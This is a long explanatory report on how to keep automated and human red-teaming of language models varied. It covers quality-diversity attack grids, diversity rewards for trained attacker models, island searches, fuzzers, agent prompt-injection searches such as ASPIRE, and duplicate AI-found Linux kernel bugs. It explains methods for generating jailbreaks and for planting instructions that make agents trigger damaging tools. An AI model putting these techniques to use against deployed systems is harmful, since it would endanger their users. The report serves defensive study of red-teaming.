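Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable under idealised conditions. In one of their tests, a learner trained with GRPO put most of its attempts on one of four equally high peaks, despite a bonus for exploring. The push toward one option weakens as failures become rarer, because the advantages shrink toward zero. Still, the usual remedy in a research community, collecting more evidence before giving up on an option, would not help much here, because more accurate success rates would not stop the attacker from dropping one of two equally good attack types.

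Slower learning did not help much either, unlike in Zollman's sparse networks. Tava's attacker with half the learning rate kept more variety at each stage, but largely because it had learned less. When between 40 and 50 percent of attacks worked, average retention was 0.75 in that run and 0.93 in ordinary co-training. These averages come from only a few points in each run, but they give no reason to think that slower training makes attacks more varied at the same success rate.

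An organiser can stop training earlier, or keep the attacks from every stage. At iteration 8 of the co-trained run, the attacker succeeded at least once in eight attempts on 24 of the 26 test requests, and its retention was still 1.1. Further training mostly made individual attacks more reliable, which adds little to coverage. One run isn't enough to show that iteration 8 is the right place to stop, but a team that tracks both retention and the number of requests with at least one successful attack could choose its own stopping point.

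Running a narrowed model for longer is less promising than adding a second model. When d'Aliberti and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 512 answers to each problem in a programming set, it found fewer than 2 percent of the known solutions. Pooling answers from two independent models covered more solutions than either model found alone, because the models had settled on different answers.

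Several copies of the same attacker may not have this benefit. Tava's three runs used different random seeds and ran independently, yet all three ended with hypothetical framing as the largest family of successful attacks. This is another example of correlated search, and it suggests that an organiser who wants several attacker models should start from different base models.

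## Attacker populations and fuzzers that exchange part of what they find

An attacker model that learns only from success tends to repeat itself. Designers of automated searches can counter this by storing attacks by type, so that a strong attack can't displace attacks of other types, by rewarding attacks for being new, or by running several searches that exchange only some of their results. In most of these designs, the searches still build on each other's results. Researchers have compared some of these designs with versions that share less.

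### A grid with one attack in each cell

Evolutionary computation improves solutions by repeatedly varying them and keeping the better ones. Quality-diversity search is a branch of it that looks for the best solution of each kind rather than the best one overall. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of search to attack language models. Its archive is a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud, by ten attack styles, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds the best attack the search has found for that combination.

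One step of the search goes like this:

1. The program picks an attack from the grid at random, for example a role-play attack about planning a crime.
2. It picks a different cell as the destination, for example misspelled requests about fraud. It favours cells whose current attacks are weak.
3. A language model rewrites the attack twice, first to fit the new risk and then to fit the new style.
4. The program discards the result if its wording is too close to the original. At the setting Samvelyan and colleagues used, this removed about 24 percent of new attacks.
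5. The target model answers the new attack. Another model compares this answer with the answer to the attack already in the destination cell, and the attack that drew the more harmful answer gets the cell.

In a grid, a new attack competes only with the one already in its cell. In the earlier example, training made translations rarer because stories worked slightly more often. A grid would put stories and translations in different cells, so the translations would survive.

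After 2,000 steps, 92 percent of the attacks in the grid worked against small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, which were among the best-protected open models of the time. The figure was 98 percent for two less protected models.

Samvelyan and colleagues also tested two versions without exchange between cells. One wrote every attack from scratch, the other varied attacks only within their own cells, and both had lower success rates than the full method. They also used the method to find trivia questions that a model answers wrongly. Building on earlier questions filled 97 percent of the cells, compared with 90 percent when the program wrote each question from scratch, and produced more varied questions. In this case, sharing increased both coverage and variety because the program used each success as material for a different cell.

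### What a full grid can hide

Removing the wording check in step 4 raised the success rate from 92 to 99 percent, but it also raised the score for shared wording among the attacks from 0.42 to 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1. The categories overlap, so one effective attack could spread to many cells with small changes. An organiser who counted only the cells with a working attack would have preferred the version without the check.

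The program also never checks that an attack belongs in its cell. It relies on the rewriting model to follow its instruction, which avoids the mistakes a classifier would make. One of the two models that scored the finished attacks checked whether the harmful answer matched the cell's risk category, but neither checked the attack style. Ten filled cells, each meant for a different style, may therefore contain fewer than ten styles.

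Keeping one attack per cell also discards useful findings. If two attacks in a cell exploit different flaws, the search deletes the less effective attack, even though the developer needs to fix both flaws. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest that a cell could hold several attacks. A red team could also save every successful attack in a separate file and use the grid only to decide where to search next.

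Because the ten risk categories are fixed, the search will not aim for failures outside them. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that future versions discover their own categories. Until then, an organiser could ask a few testers to work without seeing the grid, then check whether their findings fit into it.

A grid's apparent coverage also depends on which judge is used to measure success. Samvelyan and colleagues also tested the method on 100 specific harmful behaviours. One judge counted 66 successful attacks across 41 behaviours, and another counted 8 across 7.

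They also repaired a model by training Llama 2 to refuse attacks from 12 runs of the search. When they tested it on attacks from three other runs, the success rate of those attacks fell from 92 percent to 0.3 percent. But when they ran a new search against the repaired model, 39 percent of the attacks in the new grid worked. Both tests used the same categories, so the difference comes from letting the search adapt to the repaired model. Teams that exchange old attacks can use them to check a repair, but a good result means little until someone has run a new search against the repaired model.

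### Rewarding an attack for being different

The grid method uses language models without further training. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker and tried to keep it varied by generating its goals separately. A language model draws up a long list of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging whether an attack achieved it, and the attacker learns to achieve whichever goal it receives. In an example from OpenAI, where the method originated, GPT-4 Turbo lists kinds of illicit advice that ChatGPT should not give, and a separate attacker tries to obtain each kind.

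Different goals don't guarantee different methods, since an attacker can put every request into the same template. Beutel and colleagues therefore had the attacker make several attempts at each goal and rewarded each later attempt for differing from the ones before it:

diversity reward = 1 − similarity to the most similar earlier attempt

If an attack's similarities to three earlier attempts are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, its reward is 0.1, which is one minus the highest similarity. Using the average similarity instead would give a reward of 0.47, so an attacker could get a fairly high reward for nearly copying one earlier attempt if it had also made some different ones. One version of the method first removes the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, so that similarity depends mainly on style.

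The attacker's reward multiplies the rewards for success and diversity instead of adding them. An attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for diversity gets 0.09, while one that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.25. If the rewards were added, both attacks would get 1.0, and the attacker could ignore diversity. The full reward also includes a penalty for length, because attackers had made their attacks look more varied by adding arbitrary text.

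The table shows results against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over ten attempts per goal and three training runs for each trained method. Both variety measures use distances between texts, and higher values mean more variety.

| How the attacker learned | Success rate | Variety overall | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, one example to follow | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
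| Penalty for resembling earlier batches | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Assigned goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Assigned goals and diversity reward | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with diversity measured on style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Compared with rewarding success alone, assigning goals lowered success by 7 points and produced about five times as much variety. The differences among the last three rows are less certain because results varied a lot from run to run. Variety scores can also overstate how varied the attacks are. Attackers trained with a penalty for resembling earlier batches scored four times as high on variety as those trained on success alone, but Beutel and colleagues found their attacks fairly uniform when they read them.

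The attackers also usually got a harmful answer without achieving their assigned goal. Only 15 percent of attacks achieved the goal without a diversity reward, and only 3 percent did with one. Half of the success reward came from a general measure of harm, which was easier to satisfy than the goal. In a second task, attackers hid instructions in material that an assistant reads, and the assigned goal was the only measure of success. The trained attackers achieved it in 32 to 42 percent of attempts. An organiser who assigns areas to different teams should expect the same problem if teams get the same credit for a success in any area.

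### What a new attack has to differ from

Beutel and colleagues compared each attack with the same attacker's earlier attempts at the same goal. Two methods from late 2026 use broader comparisons.

Song and colleagues train an attacker with a bonus for strategies that few other attacks in the same training group use. A language model labels the strategies in each attack. For an attack that uses a single strategy, the bonus is −ln(p), where p is that strategy's share of the group's effective attacks. If three effective attacks use stories and one uses translation, each story attack gets a bonus of −ln(0.75), or 0.29, and the translation attack gets −ln(0.25), or 1.39. Attacks below a threshold of effectiveness get no bonus, however new they are.

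Against three leading models, this attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest rival method. Song and colleagues counted them using a different list from the one used in training, so it is less likely that the attacker had only learned to work through its training list. The greater variety reduced its success rate only a little. With ten tries per request, it succeeded on 98.8 percent of AdvBench requests against the model it had trained on.

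He and colleagues compare each attack with everything the search has found so far. A language model describes how each successful attack works, and a program condenses these descriptions into a list of basic strategies. Another model grades, from 0 to 1, how completely the list explains each new attack. The bonus is 1 minus this grade if the attack succeeds and zero if it fails, so a successful attack with a grade of 0.9 earns 0.1.

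The program rebuilds the list at regular intervals because the attacker could otherwise find one strategy that wasn't on it and repeat that strategy forever. It also keeps the old entries, because if the list covered only recent attacks, the attacker could rotate among a few old ones.

In the test on unfamiliar attacks described earlier, this method's lists reached average grades of about 0.60 and 0.77 for the two target models, compared with about 0.20 and 0.35 for the attacker whose grade had levelled off. Defenders trained on the resulting attacks also held up well, with attacks that adapted to the defender succeeding on 0 to 10 percent of tasks in one benchmark. But He and colleagues also changed how the defender learns, so this result doesn't show how much the variety of the attacks contributed.

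All these methods use past findings as a record of what to avoid. They apply the earlier point about human teams, that sharing a success does little harm if repeating it earns no reward.

Diversity rewards can also disrupt training. In experiments reported in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), an extra reward for variety sometimes produced attackers that were more varied and more successful in unfamiliar settings. But it also made learning less stable, and some runs collapsed, producing very poor attackers. An organiser who uses such a reward should plan for several runs and expect to discard some.

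### Separate populations with occasional exchange

The island model in evolutionary computation closely resembles the semi-isolated human groups described earlier. A program using this model divides its solutions into several populations, or islands, that evolve separately. From time to time, it copies a few solutions from one island to another, which is called migration. The designer chooses how often migration happens and how many solutions the program copies.

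In a hypothetical ring of eight islands, each with 64 attacks, one island produces an attack that beats all the others. Its copies double every generation, so it fills its own island in six generations. If each island sends its best attack to the next one every 10 generations, this attack fills all eight islands by generation 76. If migration happens every 100 generations, it would take until generation 706 to fill them all, and a 500-generation search would end before two of the islands had received the attack.

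In this example, how often attacks migrate matters much more than how many migrate at once. Sending 16 copies of an attack instead of one lets it take over an island in two generations rather than six, a small difference when migrations are 100 generations apart. Even a single migrant can make two islands alike if it wins every competition after it arrives.

Infrequent migration therefore delays convergence but does not prevent it, which may be enough when the search needs only one good solution. A red team that wants coverage should also save successful attacks before each migration, because incoming attacks may replace them. Alternatively, each island could use a different scoring rule, so that the best attack on one isn't automatically the best on another.

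FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, uses a language model to write programs that solve mathematical problems, and evolves them in separate islands. Every four hours, the system clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each one with the best program from a surviving island. AlphaEvolve, a successor from 2025, combines islands with ideas from quality-diversity grids. FunSearch's resets make sense when every program competes for the same high score. They would be a poor choice for a red team, because an island that had found a rare but unreliable type of attack would be among the first cleared.

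The experiments of Samvelyan and colleagues are more direct evidence about red teaming, since each cell of their grid resembles a small island. The search was less successful when attacks could not move between cells, but the cells filled with similar attacks when they could move without a check on wording. The best compromise was to let attacks move but require each one to change on the way. A red team could likewise pass a finding to another team and ask it to apply the finding to a different risk or by a different method.

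### Fuzzers that trade inputs

Software testers have shared findings between automated searches for longer. A fuzzer is a program that feeds large numbers of unusual inputs to other software to try to make it crash. Many fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input reaches. If an input reaches a part that no earlier one did, the fuzzer saves it as a seed and varies it to make new inputs. In collaborative fuzzing, several fuzzers test the same software and exchange their seeds.

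The exchange is most useful when the fuzzers work differently. Suppose a program continues only if four bytes of the input have an exact value. A fuzzer that changes bytes at random has about one chance in 4.3 billion of guessing it on each try. Another kind of fuzzer can calculate the value by analysing the program's conditions, but it's slow. If the slower fuzzer shares an input that passes the check, the random fuzzer can quickly try thousands of variations on the code behind it. Neither would have got as far alone, and a second copy of the random fuzzer would have been stuck at the same check.

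EnFuzz, a 2019 system by Yuanliang Chen and colleagues, combined fuzzers that differed in how they measured coverage, generated inputs and selected seeds. Each fuzzer kept its own seeds and added the ones that reached new code to a shared pool. The system periodically passed these seeds to the other fuzzers. On 24 widely used applications, the combination reached more code and found more bugs than the individual fuzzers did with the same computing resources. It also found 60 new vulnerabilities in software that others had already fuzzed heavily.

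Chen and colleagues chose their fuzzers by judgement. Cupid, a 2020 system by Emre Güler and colleagues, runs each fuzzer alone and uses the results to predict which ones will complement each other. Its selection reached more code than two combinations experts picked by hand, and cut the time needed to reach 95 percent of the coverage by 90 percent.

The best fuzzer's best partner is not necessarily the second-best fuzzer. In an invented example, a program has 200 hard-to-reach branches (alternative routes through its code), in two groups of 100.

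| Fuzzers | Reached in group 1 | Reached in group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Y alone | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Two independent copies of X | 99 | 19 | 118 |
| X and Y | 91 | 73 | 164 |

Adding Y, the weaker fuzzer, to X gains 64 branches, while adding a second X gains only 18. These figures assume that the fuzzers exchange nothing. Exchanging seeds could raise the total further by helping each fuzzer reach branches it would not have reached alone.

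Collaborative fuzzing is the best argument for sharing early and often, but red teams can only partly copy the features that make sharing work there. Fuzzers keep a seed because it reaches new code, so they don't build on one that reaches only familiar code, however easily it works. They also exchange intermediate steps, most of which are not bugs. For the email assistant, an intermediate step might be a message that makes it open an attachment, even if nothing harmful follows. Red teams that report only finished attacks never share these steps, although another team might know how to continue from one.

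Red teams lack a test for novelty that is as easy to run and as reliable as a fuzzer's measure of code coverage. A language model runs much the same code whether it refuses a request or answers it, so code coverage is little help in identifying which weakness an attack has used. Red teams have to rely on categories or on another model's judgement instead, and attackers can learn to satisfy either without finding anything new. When the target is an AI agent, a team can also record which tools the agent used and what it changed, which is closer to what a fuzzer measures.

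### Measuring how evenly findings are spread

A count of attack types gives the same credit to a type that one attack reached as to a type that a hundred reached. Two measures from *ASPIRE*, the automated red-teaming system for AI agents mentioned earlier, take these proportions into account. If there are K possible types and p is the share of findings that belong to a given type, they are:

normalised entropy = −Σ p ln(p) / ln(K)

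Gini–Simpson index = 1 − Σ p²

The symbol Σ means a sum over all types, and a type with no findings contributes zero. Normalised entropy is 0 if all the findings are of one type and 1 if they are equally divided among all K types. The Gini–Simpson index is the chance that two findings drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, belong to different types. With four types, its highest value is 0.75.

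Here are four searches that each made 20 findings:

| Findings of each type | Types reached | Normalised entropy | Gini–Simpson index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 14, 2, 2, 2 | 4 of 4 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 10, 10, 0, 0 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20, 0, 0, 0 | 1 of 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two measures rank the middle rows differently. Entropy is more sensitive to rare types, so the search that found all four types scores higher on it. The Gini–Simpson index depends mostly on the common types, and the search that found only two scores slightly higher on it because no single type dominates its results. For a red team that needs to know about every serious failure, the search that found all four is clearly better, so neither measure can replace the count of types.

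Entropy also depends on the list of types. If the designer of the third search had listed only the two types it found, its normalised entropy would be 1 instead of 0.5. A report should therefore give K and explain how the list was chosen. It also helps to count each distinct flaw once, as *ASPIRE* does, so that a hundred copies of one attack don't change the score.

*ASPIRE* reports both measures for four attacker models. The entropy of their attack methods was almost the same, between 0.77 and 0.79. The entropy of the harmful consequences they achieved ranged from 0.90 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.59 for the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and the Gini–Simpson index from 0.74 to 0.48. An organiser who measured only the methods would conclude that the four models searched equally widely.

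### Two systems that steer toward gaps

*AutoRedClaw* sorts attacks into 108 pairs of risk and strategy. It keeps a running summary of its findings, which counts the successes in each category and describes the recurring settings, phrasings and justifications. It then instructs the attack-writing model to favour neglected categories and avoid the recurring patterns. According to the paper, a model without this guidance tends to return to a few familiar pairs.

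By the count given earlier, attacks that come from the agent's surroundings had reached only about 65 of the 108 pairs after 150 successes, while 150 successes spread at random would reach about 81 on average. Their spread was therefore uneven, perhaps because some pairs are much harder to attack successfully. Coverage kept growing after the first 500 successes, and a benchmark of 330 cases that the researchers selected from the results includes 100 pairs. They give no results for a version without the summary, so we can't tell how much the summary helped.

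*ASPIRE* compares different versions of its search. It gives two language-model searchers different instructions. The explorer looks for consequences that nobody has achieved yet, while the exploiter repeats, repairs and extends promising attacks. Both work from the same map of the target, which records how outside text could reach the agent's tools and which routes have worked, failed or gone untested. The system counts a flaw as distinct if it has a new combination of consequence, method and place where the attacker hid the instructions.

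| Searchers | Distinct flaws found | Share of tests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiter only | 24 | 45.5% |
| Explorer only | 81 | 40.0% |
| Both | 96 | 52.4% |

The exploiter had a higher success rate than the explorer but found less than a third as many flaws. Together they had the highest success rate and found the most flaws. The pair may have had an advantage because each searcher can propose up to eight tests a round, so two can run more tests than one. But when a single general-purpose model replaced both and used the same map, the success rate fell from 52.4 to 34.7 percent on one benchmark, which suggests that dividing the roles helped.

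How complete the search looks depends on what one counts. The attacks reached all 27 places where an outsider could plant text and 60 of the 61 tools that read such text. They triggered only 52 of the 90 tools that can change something, for example by sending money or deleting a file. On the more complex of the two benchmarks, they triggered 27 of 63 such tools. An organiser who reported only the entry points would have called the search complete, even though the attacks never triggered 38 of the 90 tools that can do direct damage.

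*ASPIRE* also passes lessons from one run to the next, but these are advice on how to search rather than working attacks. A lesson might be to try another entry point after repeated refusals, or to abandon a route that has stopped producing anything new. The system can ignore a lesson if evidence from the current target contradicts it. Across four attacker models, the lessons raised the average success rate by about 7 percentage points on each benchmark. The paper does not report whether they also raised the number of distinct flaws found, and advice about where to search could still lead every run to the same places.

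## Duplicate AI-found bugs on the Linux kernel's private security list

In 2026, Linux kernel developers began receiving reports of the same security bugs from several people at once. The reporters wrote to a private list and couldn't see what anyone else had sent. The duplicates suggest that keeping searchers apart isn't enough to make them search differently.

### From two reports a week to ten a day

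Until that spring, reporters were expected to keep security bugs private. Under an earlier version of *Security bugs*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, they were asked to write to the maintainers of the affected code and copy the security list, which only a group of security officers reads. They could use a public list if the bug was already public or trivial to discover, for example with a scanning tool that anyone could run.

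At first, AI-written reports were mostly a nuisance. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who manages the stable kernel releases, said in 2025 that about one hallucinated report arrived each week (LWN, *Quote of the week*, 2025). Willy Tarreau, another longtime kernel developer, wrote in a comment reposted in April by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) that the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. Over the following year this rose to perhaps 10 a week, an increase Tarreau attributed entirely to "AI slop", and from the start of 2026 it rose to between 5 and 10 a day.

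Most of the 2026 reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them. Every day, the team also saw two people report the same bug after using the same tool or slightly different ones. Tarreau said this had never happened before.

On April 26, Tarreau proposed new reporting rules in *Documentation* (2026), planning to proceed in small steps and observe the effects. Four days later, Kroah-Hartman wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that different groups were sending duplicate reports within the few days it took to merge a fix. A member of another project had just described duplicates arriving during embargoes, when those who know about a bug agree to keep it secret.

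On May 6 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, suggested the simpler rule that any security bug found with ordinary AI tools is public. Tarreau thought this "only 99.9% true". The team had received up to three reports of one issue within two days, but skill with the tools mattered, and luck even more, so a reporter might occasionally have found something that nobody else would. Tarreau wanted to leave room for such cases, which was difficult because most reporters already believed they had done something exceptional.

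The wording that Tarreau sent two days later requires anyone who used AI to identify a bug to treat it as public, without exception, because such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Later that month, Torvalds drew attention to the new rule and called the security list "almost entirely unmanageable", as TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* reports. Its members were spending their time forwarding reports or replying that the bug had been fixed a week or a month before. Torvalds added that keeping these bugs on a private list made the duplication worse. Only the security team could search that list, so other people could not check it before reporting a bug, as they can with a public list.

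### Similar tools, easy bugs or more reports

The duplicates alone don't prove that the reporters searched alike, because more reports also create more pairs that could match. Three reports in a week make 3 possible pairs, while fifty make 1,225, so the number of matching pairs would have risen about 400-fold even if people had searched exactly as before.

A rough calculation suggests that the volume of reports doesn't fully explain the duplicates. If 50 reports arrive in a week, each about a bug drawn at random from 1,500 that are equally easy to find, they form 1,225 pairs, and the expected number of matching pairs is 1,225 / 1,500, or less than one. (Linux 7.2 alone fixed more than 1,500 vulnerabilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.) In early May, Tarreau counted about one duplicate a day. Chance would produce seven a week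 only if the reporters were drawing from about 175 bugs.

Torvalds blamed the duplicates on people "finding the same things with the same tools", which is correlated search. Some of the clustering may be due to the bugs rather than the tools, since software inspectors who worked alone also tended to find the same easy faults. Shared prompts could also add to the duplication. *LLMs and the kernel security process* (Kroah-Hartman, 2026) gives a sample prompt that asks a model to find a vulnerability and write up the most serious one. Two people who run the same model with this prompt might get partly different lists of bugs but could easily report the same one.

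In an August talk summarised in *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités* (Samuel, 2026), Kroah-Hartman suggested another explanation: when one user finds a bug with a public AI service, the service passes the result on to others who ask similar questions. If so, the reporters were never isolated from one another. A reader replied to Samuel that everyone may simply be using the same four or five models with the same kinds of request.

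One test supports the reader's explanation. Tarreau asked a local model, which runs on the user's own machine, to look for one class of bug throughout the kernel's networking code. Without any hint, it found a bug that had recently become public. A local model doesn't receive other users' results, and this bug was probably too recent to be in its training data. This was only one bug, but it suggests that red teams would still report duplicates if they just moved to private copies of similar models.

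### Publishing the flaw and withholding the reproducer

The May rule asked reporters to describe an AI-found bug publicly and mention that they had a reproducer (the code or steps that trigger the bug), but to withhold it unless maintainers asked for it privately. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a revision that Torvalds merged in November. Under the revision, reporters send the fix and a description through the public process, without details of how to exploit the bug, and send the full report and the reproducer privately to the maintainers.

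For the email assistant, this would mean publishing the flaw and its repair but not the malicious message, so that other teams would have no finished attack to copy. The kernel developers had a different reason for withholding reproducers. Tarreau wanted to slow down attackers who can't write their own exploits, because Tarreau thought they do the most damage.

Public handling also improves the fixes. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) reports that several groups of maintainers run automatic tests on publicly posted fixes, and that an automated reviewer checks them. Fixes sent privately miss these checks.

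The developer Joshua Peisach objected that a bug anyone could find is not the same as a bug everyone knows about, and that announcing it would attract attackers. Tarreau replied that if one person's model can find a bug, someone else's probably will too, and that criminals might already have been using these bugs for weeks or months.

Tarreau's figures only partly support this. If the list was still receiving 5 to 10 reports a day, one duplicate a day means that most bugs had a single reporter. But attackers don't report the bugs they find, so a bug with one reporter may still have several finders. The revised guide's conclusion that secrecy "would protect nobody" goes further than this evidence.

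It is hard to tell whether the rule has reduced duplication, because the kernel developers don't appear to have published counts from before and after. In August, three months after the change, Kroah-Hartman was still describing very similar reports arriving almost together. The security team had meanwhile obtained funding for a full-time developer. Handling bugs in public may also have moved some of the work to other people. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, estimated that AI had driven between a third and a half of the 648 patches in one batch, all of them low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications. He wrote that the maintainers were "completely overwhelmed".

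Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that by November, Torvalds thought the flood of reports might be settling. It also notes that one part of the kernel had seen more AI-written fixes than reports. This is encouraging for the maintainers, but it doesn't show that fewer people are finding the same bugs. Rudra writes that a fair number of reports still came from people who had evidently not read the rule, possibly because two other documents still included the private list's address until late November.

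Even if everyone followed the rule, it would have a limited effect. A public list prevents a duplicate only if the second person checks it after the first has posted. When two people find the same bug on the same day, both have already done the work. Public records can therefore save maintainers from reading the same report twice, but they do less to stop people from repeating each other's searches. To avoid that, searchers would need to work on different areas or search in different ways.

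### How alike different models are

Giving each team a different language model may not vary the search enough, because different models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan, to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers per request from each, and measured similarity with embeddings. For a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers paired at random. They warn that a group of models may not be diverse if the models had similar training.

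In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that answers to different requests naturally have little in common, which makes them a poor baseline for these figures. They instead measured pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Two models could therefore have an average similarity of 0.71 even if their answers rarely expressed the same idea.

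Some of the effect remained, as between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, but the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics. Neither study collected human answers for comparison. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so organisers may be able to vary a search without changing models.

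Models can also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. When both models were wrong, more accurate pairs generally agreed more often. If the same is true of overlooking flaws, two of the best models may complement each other less than expected, even if they come from different companies.

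### Whether different models find different bugs

*HoF-Bench* (2026) ran ten models four times each on real software with 95 known vulnerabilities, all originally found by AI tools. The table shows results from the runs in which the models received extra context.

| Runs | Vulnerabilities found, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Four runs of the strongest model, GPT-5.6 luna | 65 |
| One run of each of the four leading models | 68 on average |
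| All forty runs | 84 |

With the same number of runs, four models found only about three more vulnerabilities than one model. Repetition alone helped a good deal, since a single run found on average 68 percent of what the same model found in four. Using several models was better value for money, as twelve runs split among three inexpensive models found 70 vulnerabilities for $66, while four runs of the strongest model cost $128.

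*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) describes a larger comparison, in which 24 model configurations each scanned code twice and together found 265 confirmed security flaws. Of these, 227 were found by at least two models and 38 by only one. Despite this overlap, the best configuration found only 160 flaws, so relying on it alone would have missed 40 percent. Part of that gap must come from the number of runs, because the full set had 48 and the best configuration had two.

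A different kind of tool may add more than another language model. In one project in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, every configuration found the same four flaws in all 25 runs, including a hardcoded password. The models were weaker on other classes of flaw that the conventional scanner reported, such as missing limits on resource use.

Changing a model's input can also help. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) compares detectors given a program as ordinary code, as a diagram of its grammar or as a map of the order in which its steps can run. The detector given ordinary code raised more false alarms but often caught flaws that the others missed. A red team could similarly give one searcher the assistant's source code, another a list of its tools and a third only the chat window.

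### Bugs that nobody reported

Duplicates on the kernel list show how much people's reports overlap, but not how many bugs everyone missed. If every popular model overlooks a certain class of bug, that class produces no reports and no duplicates. As with the inspectors' lists, overlap is a poor guide to how many flaws are left when people search in similar ways.

In *HoF-Bench*, all forty runs combined also missed 11 of the 95 vulnerabilities, even though AI tools had previously discovered all 95. The benchmark contains no vulnerabilities that only people or conventional tools have found, so models could miss a much larger share in practice.

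Kernel developers could get a better measure by applying capture–recapture reasoning to bugs found in other ways, such as fuzzing, manual review or an actual attack. The share of these bugs that AI users had already reported would show how well the list covers such bugs, regardless of how many duplicates it had received.

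## What external red teams are told before they start

The people who reported Linux bugs searched in similar ways even though nobody had told them where to look. External red teams, by contrast, usually get a briefing from the developer. It may explain how the system works, which risks matter most and which attacks have already succeeded. The briefing can save the teams a lot of work, but if every team reads the same one, it also gives them a shared starting point.

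### How OpenAI prepares outside testers

OpenAI has used external red teams since 2022, when it tested the image generator DALL-E 2. Ahmad and colleagues write that internal teams usually make the first decisions about what to test, because they have seen the early results and know which new abilities to expect. OpenAI then chooses testers based on those decisions. For GPT-4, it gave priority to areas such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity, and for DALL-E 3, to misleading images and bias.

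Ideally, each area to be tested comes with questions about what could go wrong, who could be harmed and who might cause the harm. OpenAI's sample list covers 16 areas, from medicine to persuasion, and includes a note that testers should help shape the questions. External testers can therefore broaden the plan, but they start from the company's version.

OpenAI also chooses which version of the system testers can use. Testing an early model without safeguards shows what the model can do, but the findings may be out of date by release. Testing a later version shows what the safeguards miss. The interface also matters because testers can try far more attacks by sending requests from their own programs than by typing into a chat window, though the chat window is closer to what ordinary users will see.

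The written instructions may describe the model, its existing safeguards, the priority risks and the format for reporting results. When OpenAI is looking for new risks, it often lets testers explore as they like. More structured campaigns name the areas to test and the imagined attackers in advance. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 found gaps in several areas, including the handling of images that could spread misinformation. Ahmad and colleagues don't compare the two approaches on the same system, so we can't tell which would find more.

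A briefing can also limit what counts as a finding. CSET (2024) describes an exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference where all participants used the same testing software and a flaw meant any behaviour that significantly violated the model's published description. This made reports easier to judge, but a harm that the description's writers had not thought of might not have qualified.

### Rewriting the instructions 45 ways

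Feffer and colleagues tested how much the instructions affect the results. In the 228 exercises and methods they reviewed, instructions differed in thirteen ways, including their length, how precisely they named a risk, and whether they gave examples or defined harm. Instructions for people often list forbidden actions, while instructions for attacker models often state that no ethical or legal limits apply.

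One experiment used five sets of instructions written for human testers by Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest added a request for a recipe for a particular poison.

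This produced 45 sets of instructions. An attacker model wrote 100 attacks from each, refined them with a standard automated method and used them against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. The table shows the success rates for the 20,812 attacks that produced usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
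|---|---|
| How precisely they named the risk | Broadly 18.3%, middling 16.1%, narrowly 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Moderately precise instructions had the lowest success rate overall, but only because of psychological harm, where the rate fell from 20.7 to 16.0 percent and then rose to 22.7 percent as the instructions became more precise. For the other two kinds of harm, the rate fell steadily. A lower success rate doesn't make precise instructions worse, because one usable recipe for a poison may matter more than several vague answers about physical harm.

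The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence because Feffer and colleagues did not add or remove them. Only the original Anthropic and UK AI Security Institute documents had examples, so the comparison is between two documents with examples and three without, however many attacks came from each. One of the three without examples was Gray Swan's, which told security professionals how to behave while breaking into a computer network. It may have been a poor guide to attacking a chatbot even with examples.

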